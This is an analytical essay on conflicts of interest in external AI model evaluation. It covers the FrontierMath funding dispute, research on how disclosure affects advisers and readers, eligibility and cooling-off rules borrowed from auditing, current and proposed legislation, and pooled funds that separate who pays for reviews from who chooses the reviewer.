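OpenAI's access mattered because a developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it never trains a model on it. If a company has five versions of a model and keeps whichever scores highest on the benchmark, the score will probably overstate that version's ability, even though the model has never seen the answers. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company wouldn't train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and said the company hadn't used FrontierMath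 data to guide the development of o3 at all.

Outsiders couldn't check this. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes a complaint by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, that OpenAI had staged the presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was.

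Epoch responded with a hold-out set, which is a group of problems kept back to test whether a model does equally well on questions its developer hasn't seen. OpenAI would receive the statements of these 50 problems but not the solutions. This is a good safeguard, though somewhat weaker than withholding the problems entirely, since a rich company could pay mathematicians to solve them. It also came late, as Epoch was still finalising the set in January, a month after OpenAI announced its score.

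Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dates the results to 18 April. The model scored about 10%, down from the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). There were innocent reasons for the drop. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. The model had also changed. ARC Prize said that every released version was smaller than the December version it had tested on its own benchmark, and an OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the product for speed and everyday use.

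The April result therefore can't show whether OpenAI's access to the problems raised its December score. A better test would run one model on both the hold-out problems and the rest, and check whether it did worse on the hold-out problems than their difficulty would predict. The result does show that a customer who bought o3 because of the December announcement got a model that was much worse at these problems than the one announced, and she couldn't have learned this from any disclosure about funding.

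Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current page for the hardest problems, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and points to a fuller statement on conflicts of interest. For a later collection of unsolved problems, Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers. On the *FrontierMath* page for that collection, Epoch promises to offer this access uniformly and never to one company alone. This policy goes beyond disclosure because it removes the advantage that people had complained about.

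The benchmark also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the collection. There is no sign that the errors were connected to OpenAI's funding. Readers who had spent 18 months arguing about the funder could not have found them, because the problems were secret.

### OpenAI and a child-safety coalition

Some child-safety organisations had a similar complaint in 2026. The San Francisco Standard reported on 1 April that OpenAI had funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, and that some of the groups supporting it hadn't known. The coalition campaigns for legislation and doesn't test models, but it relied on the credibility of outside experts.

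OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign-finance form that the company signed in California in January, confirms that it sponsored the coalition. The committee name on the form includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Child safety comes next in the name, apparently as a second sponsor, so the form doesn't prove that OpenAI was the only funder. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites the Standard's description of the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, and a Wall Street Journal report that the company had pledged $10 million to promote the proposed law.

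The claim that supporters were unaware rests on the Standard's interviews, some with people it didn't name. One non-profit leader called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading". *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French summary, reports that at least two groups left. It also includes a reply from the coalition's members and an OpenAI executive, who said they were fighting for the country's strongest law on AI and child safety. The reply doesn't address what the emails had left out. The evidence is enough to conclude that OpenAI sponsored the coalition and that some supporters felt deceived, but not to say how many knew about the sponsorship.

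OpenAI's support for the law itself was public. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that advises parents on technology, announced jointly with the company on 9 January that both were backing it. An attentive campaigner could have made the connection, but a group that received an email in March about limits on advertising to children had no particular reason to look up a January press release or a state filing. Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog summarised the Standard's article, adds that a flyer attached to the February emails had named OpenAI in small print, and that even this was gone by March. The blog is a weak source for such a detail.

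The sponsor's name mattered to people who learned it before deciding whether to join. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that Josh Golin, the head of the child-safety group Fairplay, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role, because he didn't want the company writing its own rules. He had grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

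Both ties were disclosed, one in a line of thanks in the FrontierMath paper and the other in the coalition's registered name. But in each case, the people whose work or reputation was at stake learned of the tie afterwards, from someone other than the funder.

### How disclosure changes advisers

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advisers and found that it made them less careful.

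The researchers asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another student, who could examine the jars closely and knew the range of possible values. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only half of the estimators paired with this second group learned about the incentive. The table gives approximate averages.

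| How the adviser earned more | Advice | Estimator's final guess |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator is accurate | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| Estimator guesses high, and doesn't know this | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| Estimator guesses high, and knows this | $24.20 | $18.10 |

The estimators trusted advisers less when they knew about the conflict, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of about $3.40. But the advisers also raised their advice by $4 when the conflict was disclosed, and the estimators' extra discount of less than $3 didn't offset that. As a result, the estimators earned less with disclosure and the advisers earned more.

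Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects the client to discount what she says. She may also feel that the client has had fair warning, which makes a biased answer easier to excuse.

The advisers were students who gave anonymous advice about coins, with no reputation to lose and nobody checking on them afterwards, whereas a professional evaluator publishes under its own name and hopes to work again. The experiment also gave the advisers no way to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments in which advisers could refuse the conflict. Many more did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, apparently because they didn't want to seem biased.

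This second result may be more useful for AI. Evaluators can refuse fees, cap them or turn down shares, as several already do, and a duty to disclose makes refusal more attractive. METR, for example, can tell readers that it takes no money from developers. If nobody disclosed their ties, METR would give up the same income but get less credit for it.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow her advice because ignoring it would look like accusing her of bias. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or when somebody else told them about the conflict. A safety manager who has shared an office with an embedded evaluator for six months might feel this pressure, but a person reading a system card at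 home won't.

### How disclosure changes readers

Doctors notice who paid for a study, at least when researchers tell them. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary mentioned funding from a drug company, funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no funding source.

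The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But naming a company as the funder cut the odds that they would be willing to prescribe by about a third compared with giving no funding statement (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94), and by about half compared with naming the NIH (0.52, 0.37 to 0.71).

The discount was similar for strong and weak trials, which worried the researchers. A large, careful trial leaves a company less room to influence the result, so it probably deserves a smaller discount. If readers of AI evaluations behave the same way, a paid evaluator that spends an extra month on a thorough test may regain little of the trust it lost by taking a fee, and so would have less reason to do the extra work.

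A later trial suggests that readers may react less to disclosures in their normal work than in a survey. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which of 838 reviewers would see authors' disclosures when assessing 1,480 real manuscripts for an emergency-medicine journal. Seeing the disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of quality, even for papers whose authors had declared a conflict.

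The two results may be compatible. Kesselheim's doctors read short summaries in which the funding statement was hard to miss, while John's reviewers had a whole manuscript to think about. Experts who can examine the methods may also feel they don't need to rely on the funder's name. But John's reviewers behaved as if the conflict of interest were irrelevant, even though they were the readers best placed to connect it with a doubtful choice of method.

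No survey appears to have asked the public whether its trust in AI evaluators depends on who funds them. The nearest evidence is a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about science in general, in which 58% of Americans said they would trust a study less if an industry group had paid for it, and 57% said they would trust one more if the data were open to everyone. These answers describe how people expect to react, which may differ from how they do react when a chatbot's maker announces an impressive score. Opening the data is also difficult for AI evaluators, since many of their tests stop being useful once anyone can read them.

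### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure can be enough only if ties are disclosed in full and on time, and neither developers nor evaluators have a strong reason to ensure this. OpenAI's contract with Epoch barred disclosure for as long as it suited OpenAI, and a contractor's complaint prompted the full account. Evaluators could fix this fairly easily by refusing to sign any contract that hides the payer, or the law could make such clauses void. Neither change would reveal friendships or hopes of a job.

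Readers then have to see the disclosure, and a finding usually reaches more people than the footnote does. A journalist who reports that o3 scored 25% has no room to explain who owns the test problems, and a customer may see only a bar on a chart. A developer could name who paid for a result each time it cites one. That would help the reader of the chart, although the reviewers in John's study show that people can see a conflict and act no differently.

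The hardest assumption is that readers know how much to discount. Suppose a reader thinks that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A strict evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so its approval should make her 83% confident that the model is safe. A lenient evaluator passes 98% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, so its approval should make her only 62% confident. If she learns that the developer paid for the review, she has more reason to suspect leniency, but she still can't tell which kind of evaluator she is dealing with. (A failing verdict would be convincing from either one. She should be about 94% sure that the model is dangerous after hearing it from the strict evaluator and 95% after hearing it from the lenient one.)

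She can't choose between 83% and 62% without knowing how often the evaluator lets dangerous models through. A disclosure of financial ties doesn't include that rate, but a second team could estimate it by repeating the tests. Without those repeated tests, suspicious readers will discount honest evaluators' results too heavily, while trusting readers won't discount those of lenient evaluators enough.

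Disclosure also helps only if it doesn't make the reviewer worse. The coin experiment is a reason to worry that it might, but probably not a strong one for evaluators who expect somebody to check their work. The risk seems greater for individual advisers and red-teamers, whose opinions leave less of a record. An adviser who has declared her consulting fee at the start of a meeting may then feel free to speak in the company's favor.

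Even a reader who judges correctly how much to distrust a source needs a way to act on her doubts. A doctor who distrusts a company's trial can prescribe an older drug, but a hospital that distrusts a paid evaluation of an unreleased model can't order another one, because only the developer can grant access. The hospital could still wait or buy a different model. But the people most at risk from a model that helps someone make a weapon may never use it, so they can't protect themselves by reading even a complete disclosure.

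Disclosure is still necessary for stronger remedies to work, because nobody can enforce a limit on ties that nobody reports.

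## Rules on who may serve as a reviewer

Rules on who may serve as a reviewer address conflicts of interest before the review starts, by excluding some people and firms or requiring others to give something up first. Disclosure, by contrast, leaves each reader to decide what to do about a conflict. Accountants and safety inspectors have worked under eligibility rules for decades. In AI, a few evaluators and researchers have written voluntary rules since 2025, and legislators have begun to add their own.

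### Declarations and recusal

A declaration of interests is a form on which candidates list their ties before they are appointed. Unlike an acknowledgment in a finished paper, it reaches someone who can still reject the candidate. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, reports that experts for the European Food Safety Authority must declare their investments, jobs, consultancy, advisory seats, research funding and patents over the preceding five years. The authority publishes the declarations, as does the European Medicines Agency, so a journalist or a rival can spot an omission.

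Whoever reads the form can accept the candidate, ask her to sell shares or drop a contract, or recuse her, which means keeping her away from particular work. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation.

Recusal works well when only one member of a larger team has the tie. If one of six evaluators is married to an engineer at the developer, she can work on another company's model during the evaluation. But if she runs the evaluation firm, the other five still depend on her for their salaries and promotions, so her recusal achieves much less. Recusal also can't fix a tie held by the whole organisation. When a firm earns a third of its income from one developer, everyone who works there has some reason to care about that developer's goodwill.

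### Other services and shares

The best-known limits on a reviewer's other business come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company and about $27 million for other work. The Act bars auditors from selling an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems, and lets the regulator add more. An auditor may still sell the client other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit) approves them in advance.

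The list addresses two worries. An auditor who designed a client's accounting system would later be checking her own work, and an auditor with a big consulting contract could lose it by being strict. An AI evaluator could face either problem. A firm that built a developer's filter against questions about bioweapons would be a poor judge of whether the filter works, even if it tested the filter for free. A firm that sells the developer's model to other companies would be judging a product it wants people to buy.

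The ban on auditors' shareholdings is older than the Act. Under the SEC's rules, an audit firm can't directly own any shares in its client, however few. Neither can members of the audit team, their superiors, or their spouses and dependants. A junior employee in another office who has nothing to do with the audit may usually own some shares, and the rules allow a small indirect stake through a diversified fund. Rules for AI evaluators would need the same exception for funds, since many people with a pension own a little of Google's parent company.

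Shares in a private developer are harder to handle, because a former employee may be able to sell hers only when the company arranges a sale. A flat ban on shareholders could therefore keep her out of evaluation for reasons beyond her control. It seems fairer to recuse her from reviews of that developer until she has sold. She should probably not review its closest rivals either, because a harsh report on a rival could raise the value of her shares.

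### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and reviewing it, or between reviewing it and going to work there. A gap before a review guards against loyalty to a former employer, or resentment of one. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, restricts experts who have worked for a drug company within the past three years, and counts advisory roles even if they were informal and unpaid. Requiring a gap afterward discourages reviewers from going easy on a company because they hope to join it.

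Sarbanes-Oxley lets an accountant take any job at a company she has audited, but it gives the company a reason to wait before hiring her for a top post. If she becomes its chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant within about a year of working on the audit, her old firm can no longer do the audit, and the company has to find a new auditor.

This rule could backfire if applied to AI evaluators. Listed companies must have an auditor, but most AI developers can still choose whether to have an evaluator. If an evaluator had to withdraw whenever its team leader joined the developer, a rich developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring the leader. It would be safer to restrict the team leader's move instead, though that is harder on the individual. Uuk proposes such a restriction for experts whom the European Commission appoints to examine AI models. They couldn't take a job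 with any provider of general-purpose AI for 12 months afterwards, even one whose models they had never examined.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for cooling-off periods in both directions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests them, but to protect the developer's intellectual property, which calls for a different rule, one that restricts an evaluator's moves to rival companies. A contract that barred only those moves would worsen her conflict of interest, because the company she is reviewing would become her most obvious next employer, and hoping for a job there could bias her judgement.

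Rotation replaces reviewers before they grow too close to the people they review. Sarbanes-Oxley requires an audit's lead partner and the partner who checks the lead's work to hand over after five years, though the firm may keep the client for decades. Gujarat's pollution rules replaced the whole audit firm after three years. Five years would be far too long for an embedded evaluator, who may eat lunch with the developer's staff every day, whereas an accountant visits for a few weeks a year.

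*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments run continuously so that evaluators can follow changes and check that the developer has fixed the problems they found. Continuous assessment makes rotation more necessary and more disruptive. Rotating individual evaluators is easier than changing the firm, because there are so few firms to choose from. A team of six could replace one member every four months, so that nobody stayed longer than two years and each newcomer joined five colleagues who knew the systems.

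### Types of inspection body

Safety inspectors have a way of sorting whole organisations by how independent they are. ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for bodies that inspect such things as lifts and boilers, distinguished three types in its 2012 edition:

- Type A bodies have no part in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining the items they inspect, and no link that could influence the result to a company that does.
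- Type B bodies are a separate part of an organisation that does some of these things, and they inspect only for that organisation.
- Type C bodies also belong to such an organisation but may inspect for outside customers, as long as the person who supplies or services an item is not the one who inspects it.

A developer's internal safety team is closest to Type B. A consultancy that both sells a model and tests it would be Type C at best. The standard lets all three types work as inspectors, but a customer or regulator can insist on Type A and know what the label means. AI has no such labels, so a developer can call organisations "external evaluators" even if they would fall into different categories in safety inspection.

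Type A's bar on users doesn't fit AI well. Someone who inspects a factory's boiler doesn't need to own or use it, but evaluators such as METR use the leading models in their own work. Applied literally, the bar would exclude almost every competent evaluator, so an AI version would have to permit ordinary use. It could reasonably be stricter about use that the developer pays for.

### Voluntary rules for AI evaluators

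AEF-1 is the closest thing outside evaluators have to a shared standard. The AI Evaluator Forum updated its first version in December 2025. The standard sets out "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations, which Adan and colleagues summarise as access, resources, analytic autonomy and methodological transparency. An evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally should see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to refine its tests as results come in, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

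Most of these conditions concern what the developer provides. An evaluator could work under all of them and still be the developer's largest reseller, although AEF-1 would require it to disclose this. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the standard's first-named author, and two of his co-authors, Charles Foster and Michael Chen, came from METR. People who work at evaluators have an interest in asking more of developers than of themselves, but they are also well placed to know what a developer can withhold.

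METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. This covers ties that a list of banned interests would miss, such as friendships with developers' employees. But METR decides what is possible, and it may do no more than disclose a serious conflict in a report if the conflict is hard to remove. METR also refuses money from developers, a rule that leaves less to its judgement.

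*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes requiring all auditors to disclose their financial relationships, observe the cooling-off periods mentioned above, and work under standard terms of engagement. The standard terms are meant to stop a developer from approaching several evaluators and hiring the one that agrees to look at the least, as it can now. If every evaluator had to demand the same access and the same right to publish, a developer couldn't get weaker terms by shopping around, though it could still choose the evaluator with a reputation for being the most lenient.

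*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an "auditor of auditors" to enforce the rules, with the power to withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. It would be similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect audit firms and which can punish them. METR and Apollo currently police their own policies, and outsiders would probably learn of a breach only if an employee disclosed it. The paper's lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, and several of his many co-authors work for evaluators. They might all benefit if auditing AI became a recognised profession, but if they only wanted more business, they would be unlikely to ask for an inspectorate that could shut them out.

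The researchers' letter of 18 September 2026, quoted in The Straits Times, sets three conditions for embedded evaluators: no ownership or control by frontier AI companies, no "other significant commercial business" with them, and no reward that depends on the findings. The business condition covers frontier companies in general, so a firm that made much of its money from selling OpenAI's products apparently couldn't review Anthropic either. The rule for accountants is narrower, since they may sell consulting to one company and audit its competitor. A wider rule makes some sense in AI, because a scandal at one developer can hurt or help all the others. The ownership condition hardly covers minority stakes, such as Anthropic's in Goodfire. None of the three conditions covers what individual evaluators own, where they used to work or whom they know. The signatories called these conditions a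 minimum, though, and may well want more.

### One candidate under each set of rules

A hypothetical consultancy shows how much these rules differ. It has 400 staff and annual revenue of $80 million, including $12 million from reselling a developer's model to banks and hospitals. The developer offers it a fixed fee to test whether the next model can break into computer networks. The consultancy assigns six people, one of whom used to work for the developer and still owns $40,000 of its shares. All parties disclose these ties.

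The auditors' and inspectors' rules don't govern AI reviews, and METR and Apollo wrote their rules for themselves. For these four sets of rules, the table shows what would happen if the consultancy had to follow them.

| Rules | The consultancy, while it resells the model | The employee, while she owns the shares |
|---|---|---|
| American rules for auditors | Excluded | Excluded, and the firm can't serve until she sells or leaves the team |
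| ISO/IEC 17020 | Not Type A; could be Type C if other staff do the selling | A risk to impartiality that the firm must deal with |
| AEF-1 | Allowed, with disclosure | Allowed, with disclosure |
| METR's policy | Must end the tie if possible or else disclose it, and refuse the fee | Replaced if possible, otherwise disclosed |
| Apollo's published norms | No rule against reselling | Recused |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Must disclose, and probably excluded | Must disclose |
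| Letter of 18 September | Excluded if the business is "significant" | Not mentioned |

The auditors' rules exclude the consultancy because the SEC forbids most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client, apart from professional services and ordinary purchases. *Frontier AI Auditing* is less clear about whether the consultancy could serve. Its specific safeguards would only make the consultancy disclose the reselling, but it also requires auditors to be free from commercial influence, which is hard to reconcile with $12 million of sales.

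Apollo's norms would let the consultancy keep reselling if it replaced one employee, while the letter would let it keep the employee but require it to stop reselling. The letter addresses the larger problem. If a harsh report cut the developer's value by 5%, the employee would lose $2,000, while her employer would have $12 million a year at stake. The same question arises with Accenture's Anthropic business group, where the sums are far larger. The employee's shares still matter, because she decides whether an ambiguous result counts as a successful break-in.

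Type C is a compromise in which one group of staff sells the model and another tests it. This helps prevent a salesperson from slanting the tests to protect her commission, but it doesn't help much against pressure from senior management, because the same chief executive receives both the sales figures and the draft report.

AEF-1 is the most lenient of these rules towards the consultancy, but it would improve the review in ways the letter wouldn't. An evaluator with no ties would meet all the letter's conditions even if it had only three days and a chat window to test the model. The two documents are best used together, the letter to choose the evaluator and AEF-1 to set the terms of its work.

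### What public rules require

The public rules vary widely in legal force, and most of the binding American ones take effect in 2028 or later. The table relies mainly on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation, and on Uuk for the EU's rules on experts.

| Rule | Status | What it asks about independence |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for its scientific panel on AI | Adopted March 2025 | Experts must declare their interests |
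| EU code of practice | In use, for developers that sign it | Independent external evaluators must test models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit of large developers |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; reviewers to be designated by 2028 | Reviewers must show independence, but nobody has to hire them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | AI auditors must register with the state |
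| EU criteria for experts appointed by the Commission | Draft of March 2026 | Officials must consider an expert's ties to developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Licensed independent reviewers would assess large developers every six months |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Includes independent evaluation, but doesn't set out how to do it |

Illinois's law is the only enacted American measure that will require developers to undergo a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes its requirement for "an independent audit of compliance". The hypothetical consultancy is clearly a third party, but whether its audit would count as independent depends on how strictly Illinois applies that word. The law also requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which could expose a weak arrangement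 before the first audit.

California's SB 813 lets an organisation apply to a state agency for designation as an independent verification organisation if it can demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". State officials will therefore have to decide whether a reseller is independent, which no official in California currently does for AI evaluators. But a developer that dislikes the decision can still hire an undesignated firm, or none, so the designation will matter only if customers, insurers or other laws begin to require it.

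Other states are trying smaller versions. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot that lets the state choose up to five such organisations, and Virginia asked a commission to study the idea. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. A strict reading of that requirement would exclude the reseller and perhaps any evaluator that depends on developers' fees.

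The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing reviewers. A discussion draft from June 2026 would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests models. Both were still proposals in late 2026.

The White House accord is also weak, for a different reason. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed it, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters. A company that appointed the reseller, or a firm it partly owned, as a reviewer would risk criticism but no penalty under the accord.

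The EU has the most developed rules. Developers can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". One of the exceptions applies when a developer has searched early for a qualified independent evaluator and failed to find one. This is sensible in a small field, but a developer could abuse it by defining "qualified" so narrowly that only its usual contractors fit.

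The Commission can also examine a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. Its March 2026 draft listed ties that could compromise an expert's independence from a developer, including shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract within the preceding 12 months. The consultancy's resale agreement would count. But the draft only required officials to consider these ties, so they could still appoint the consultancy.

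Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, thinks the draft is too weak. It overlooks research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards, and it doesn't require experts to declare their interests, although the Commission's own rules for its scientific panel do. Uuk wants published declarations that go back three years and include close family. Under Uuk's proposal, the Commission would also have to dismiss any expert who hid a serious conflict or whose independence people could reasonably doubt. An expert who discovered a possible conflict partway through would have to step aside until the Commission decided. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it was likely to ask for more, but the comparison with food and medicines is persuasive. Experts who advise the EU on sweeteners currently have to disclose more about their past than the draft would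 have required of experts who examine frontier models.

### Whether enough reviewers would pass

Strict rules could exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. Uuk accepts that the field is small and that experience at a developer can help an evaluator. Suppose 40 people can competently test models for a certain danger, and 24 of them have worked for a developer in the past three years. A three-year ban on anyone from the industry would leave 16 people to cover every developer. They would have to work quickly, and might know less about how developers operate than those excluded.

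The number of experts lost depends on which ties the rule covers. If only eight of the 24 worked for the developer under review, a ban limited to that developer would leave 32 people eligible. A rule against current shareholdings might exclude nobody, if the owners can sell their shares. The shortage of experts also doesn't justify payment that depends on the findings. The objection is therefore strong against rules about past jobs but weak against rules about present interests that people could give up.

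Uuk's proposal makes this distinction and adds a timetable. Current ties to any provider of general-purpose AI would exclude an expert from the start, but past ties wouldn't count until 2 August 2028, so an engineer could leave a developer and immediately begin examining models for the Commission. After that date, the effect of past ties would depend on how recent they were. An engineer who left OpenAI in March 2029 couldn't take an appointment that June, even to examine a Google model. By June 2030 she could examine Google's models freely. If the model were OpenAI's, the Commission would consider her old job but could still appoint her.

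In the early years, an engineer who has just left a developer may be asked to judge a system she helped build, and Uuk's proposal wouldn't prevent this. A rule against reviewing one's own work would remove the worst cases and exclude very few people.

Another reply is that experts with conflicts of interest can contribute without deciding the result. A former employee could tell the evaluators which logs exist and which teams tend to cut corners, then leave before they judge the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary skills, and the same arrangements could keep conflicted specialists in a supporting role. This works better for facts than for judgement, because a specialist who is the only person able to tell a serious result from a trivial one is deciding the outcome even if others sign the report.

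The pool of qualified reviewers is also small partly because some people don't get the chance to learn the work. Adan and colleagues studied three exercises in which government AI safety institutes tested models together. In the 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Someone who never runs a model under test will look unqualified next time, and a rule that requires experience will exclude her. Training programmes and wider access would produce more candidates, but not within a few months.

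Limits on other business could also leave too few reviewers, because they fall mainly on large consultancies, the firms best able to hire and manage hundreds of testers at short notice. Small specialists lose little and may gain, because the limits keep out their biggest competitors. If developers needed thousands of routine checks a year, excluding every consultancy with other business might leave many of those checks undone. Regulators could require stricter independence only for the reviews that decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and accept something like Type C for the rest.

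Restrictions on later jobs may shrink the pool of reviewers more than restrictions on earlier ones. METR already struggles to compete with developers' pay, and a young researcher will hesitate to become an evaluator if she can't work for any of the best-paying employers in her field for a year afterwards. The evaluation organization could pay her for that year, but that would raise the cost of every review. A shorter ban, or one limited to the developer she reviewed, would deter fewer people while still covering the job offer most likely to influence her.

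Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028, the same year Uuk's stricter rules on past ties would start. Demand for independent reviewers would then rise just as the EU began to reject some of them, so candidates would need to start training well before 2028.

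## Separating who pays from who chooses

Eligibility rules can keep out reviewers with serious ties to a developer, but the developer may still pick the most lenient of those who remain. A stronger remedy is to have the developer pay for the review while someone else chooses the reviewer and sets its fee. Learner drivers, for example, pay for their tests but can't choose a lenient examiner or offer a higher fee.

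Separating who pays from who chooses removes the first premise of the repeat-business argument, that the developer decides whether to hire an outside reviewer and which one. A fund can take over the choice of reviewer, but only a law or a binding contract can require a developer to have a review. The reviewer may want more work as much as ever, but pleasing the developer no longer helps it get any. It might instead try to please whoever assigns the work, so its behavior may depend heavily on what they reward.

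An evaluator that a committee picks at random can still own shares in the developer, sell its products or employ people who hope to work for it. The developer also still controls the model and the records. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that changing who pays is enough.

### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues have worked out a pooled fund in some detail. They divide the work among several bodies, most of which don't exist yet. A designation body would decide which evaluators qualify and check their work, but would do no evaluations itself. A fund administrator would be part of that body but have separate governance, and neither developers nor evaluators would help run it.

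Suppose a developer is about to finish a model that may be good at breaking into computer networks. The review would go roughly like this:

1. A law makes the developer pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work its models are likely to need, with a sliding scale for smaller companies. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
2. The administrator holds the money in a ring-fenced fund, and an independent auditor checks the accounts every year.
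3. Evaluators that the designation body has approved for this kind of work submit plans, which set out the question, the methods, the evidence they need and the price.
4. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and declare their interests, throws out the technically weak plans and only then compares prices. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't choose the replacement.
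5. The administrator pays the evaluator as it reaches agreed milestones, such as handing over its evidence. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
6. The designation body re-examines some of the finished reviews. It picks some at random and adds those with high stakes or credible complaints. An evaluator with unsupported conclusions has to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that fails badly or repeatedly gets no new assignments and may lose its status.

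The administrator doesn't need the findings to make payments, and Kalkar and colleagues would rather it didn't have them, because they could affect its impartiality. Members of the committee would still soon learn from news coverage and each evaluation's public summary which evaluator had embarrassed which developer. But it would be harder for them to punish that evaluator, because they would have to follow published rules and take account of the quality checks.

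The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve may be the most valuable part of the design because it raises the chance that someone will notice a lenient review. Without it, an evaluator would have less reason to favor the developer, but careless work would be no more likely to be caught than before.

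Paying evaluators for carrying out an approved plan will discourage some of them from investigating unexpected problems. An evaluator that sees something alarming the plan didn't mention has to document and justify a change before it can be sure of being paid, so finishing the original plan may be easier. But having to justify changes also stops evaluators from quietly dropping the hardest tests.

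Kalkar and colleagues put the fund inside the designation body for efficiency. I expect this to be the weak point, because anyone who gained influence over that body could affect which evaluators qualify and, less directly, which get paid.

### A voluntary fund

In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a simpler proposal in which leading developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by bringing in the founding members and providing the initial money. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels of the time, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large listed company pays its auditors.

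| | Kalkar and colleagues | Tech Policy Press |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers have to pay? | Yes, by law | No |
| Size of the fee | Depends on the expected work | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI |
| Who holds the money | An administrator inside the designation body | An independent non-profit |
| Who picks the reviewer | An allocation committee | The fund |
| Developers' role | Technical advice, with no vote | Input alongside civil society |
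| Checks on the reviewer | Repeat tests and quality reviews | Approved methods, a second pair of eyes, and rotation |

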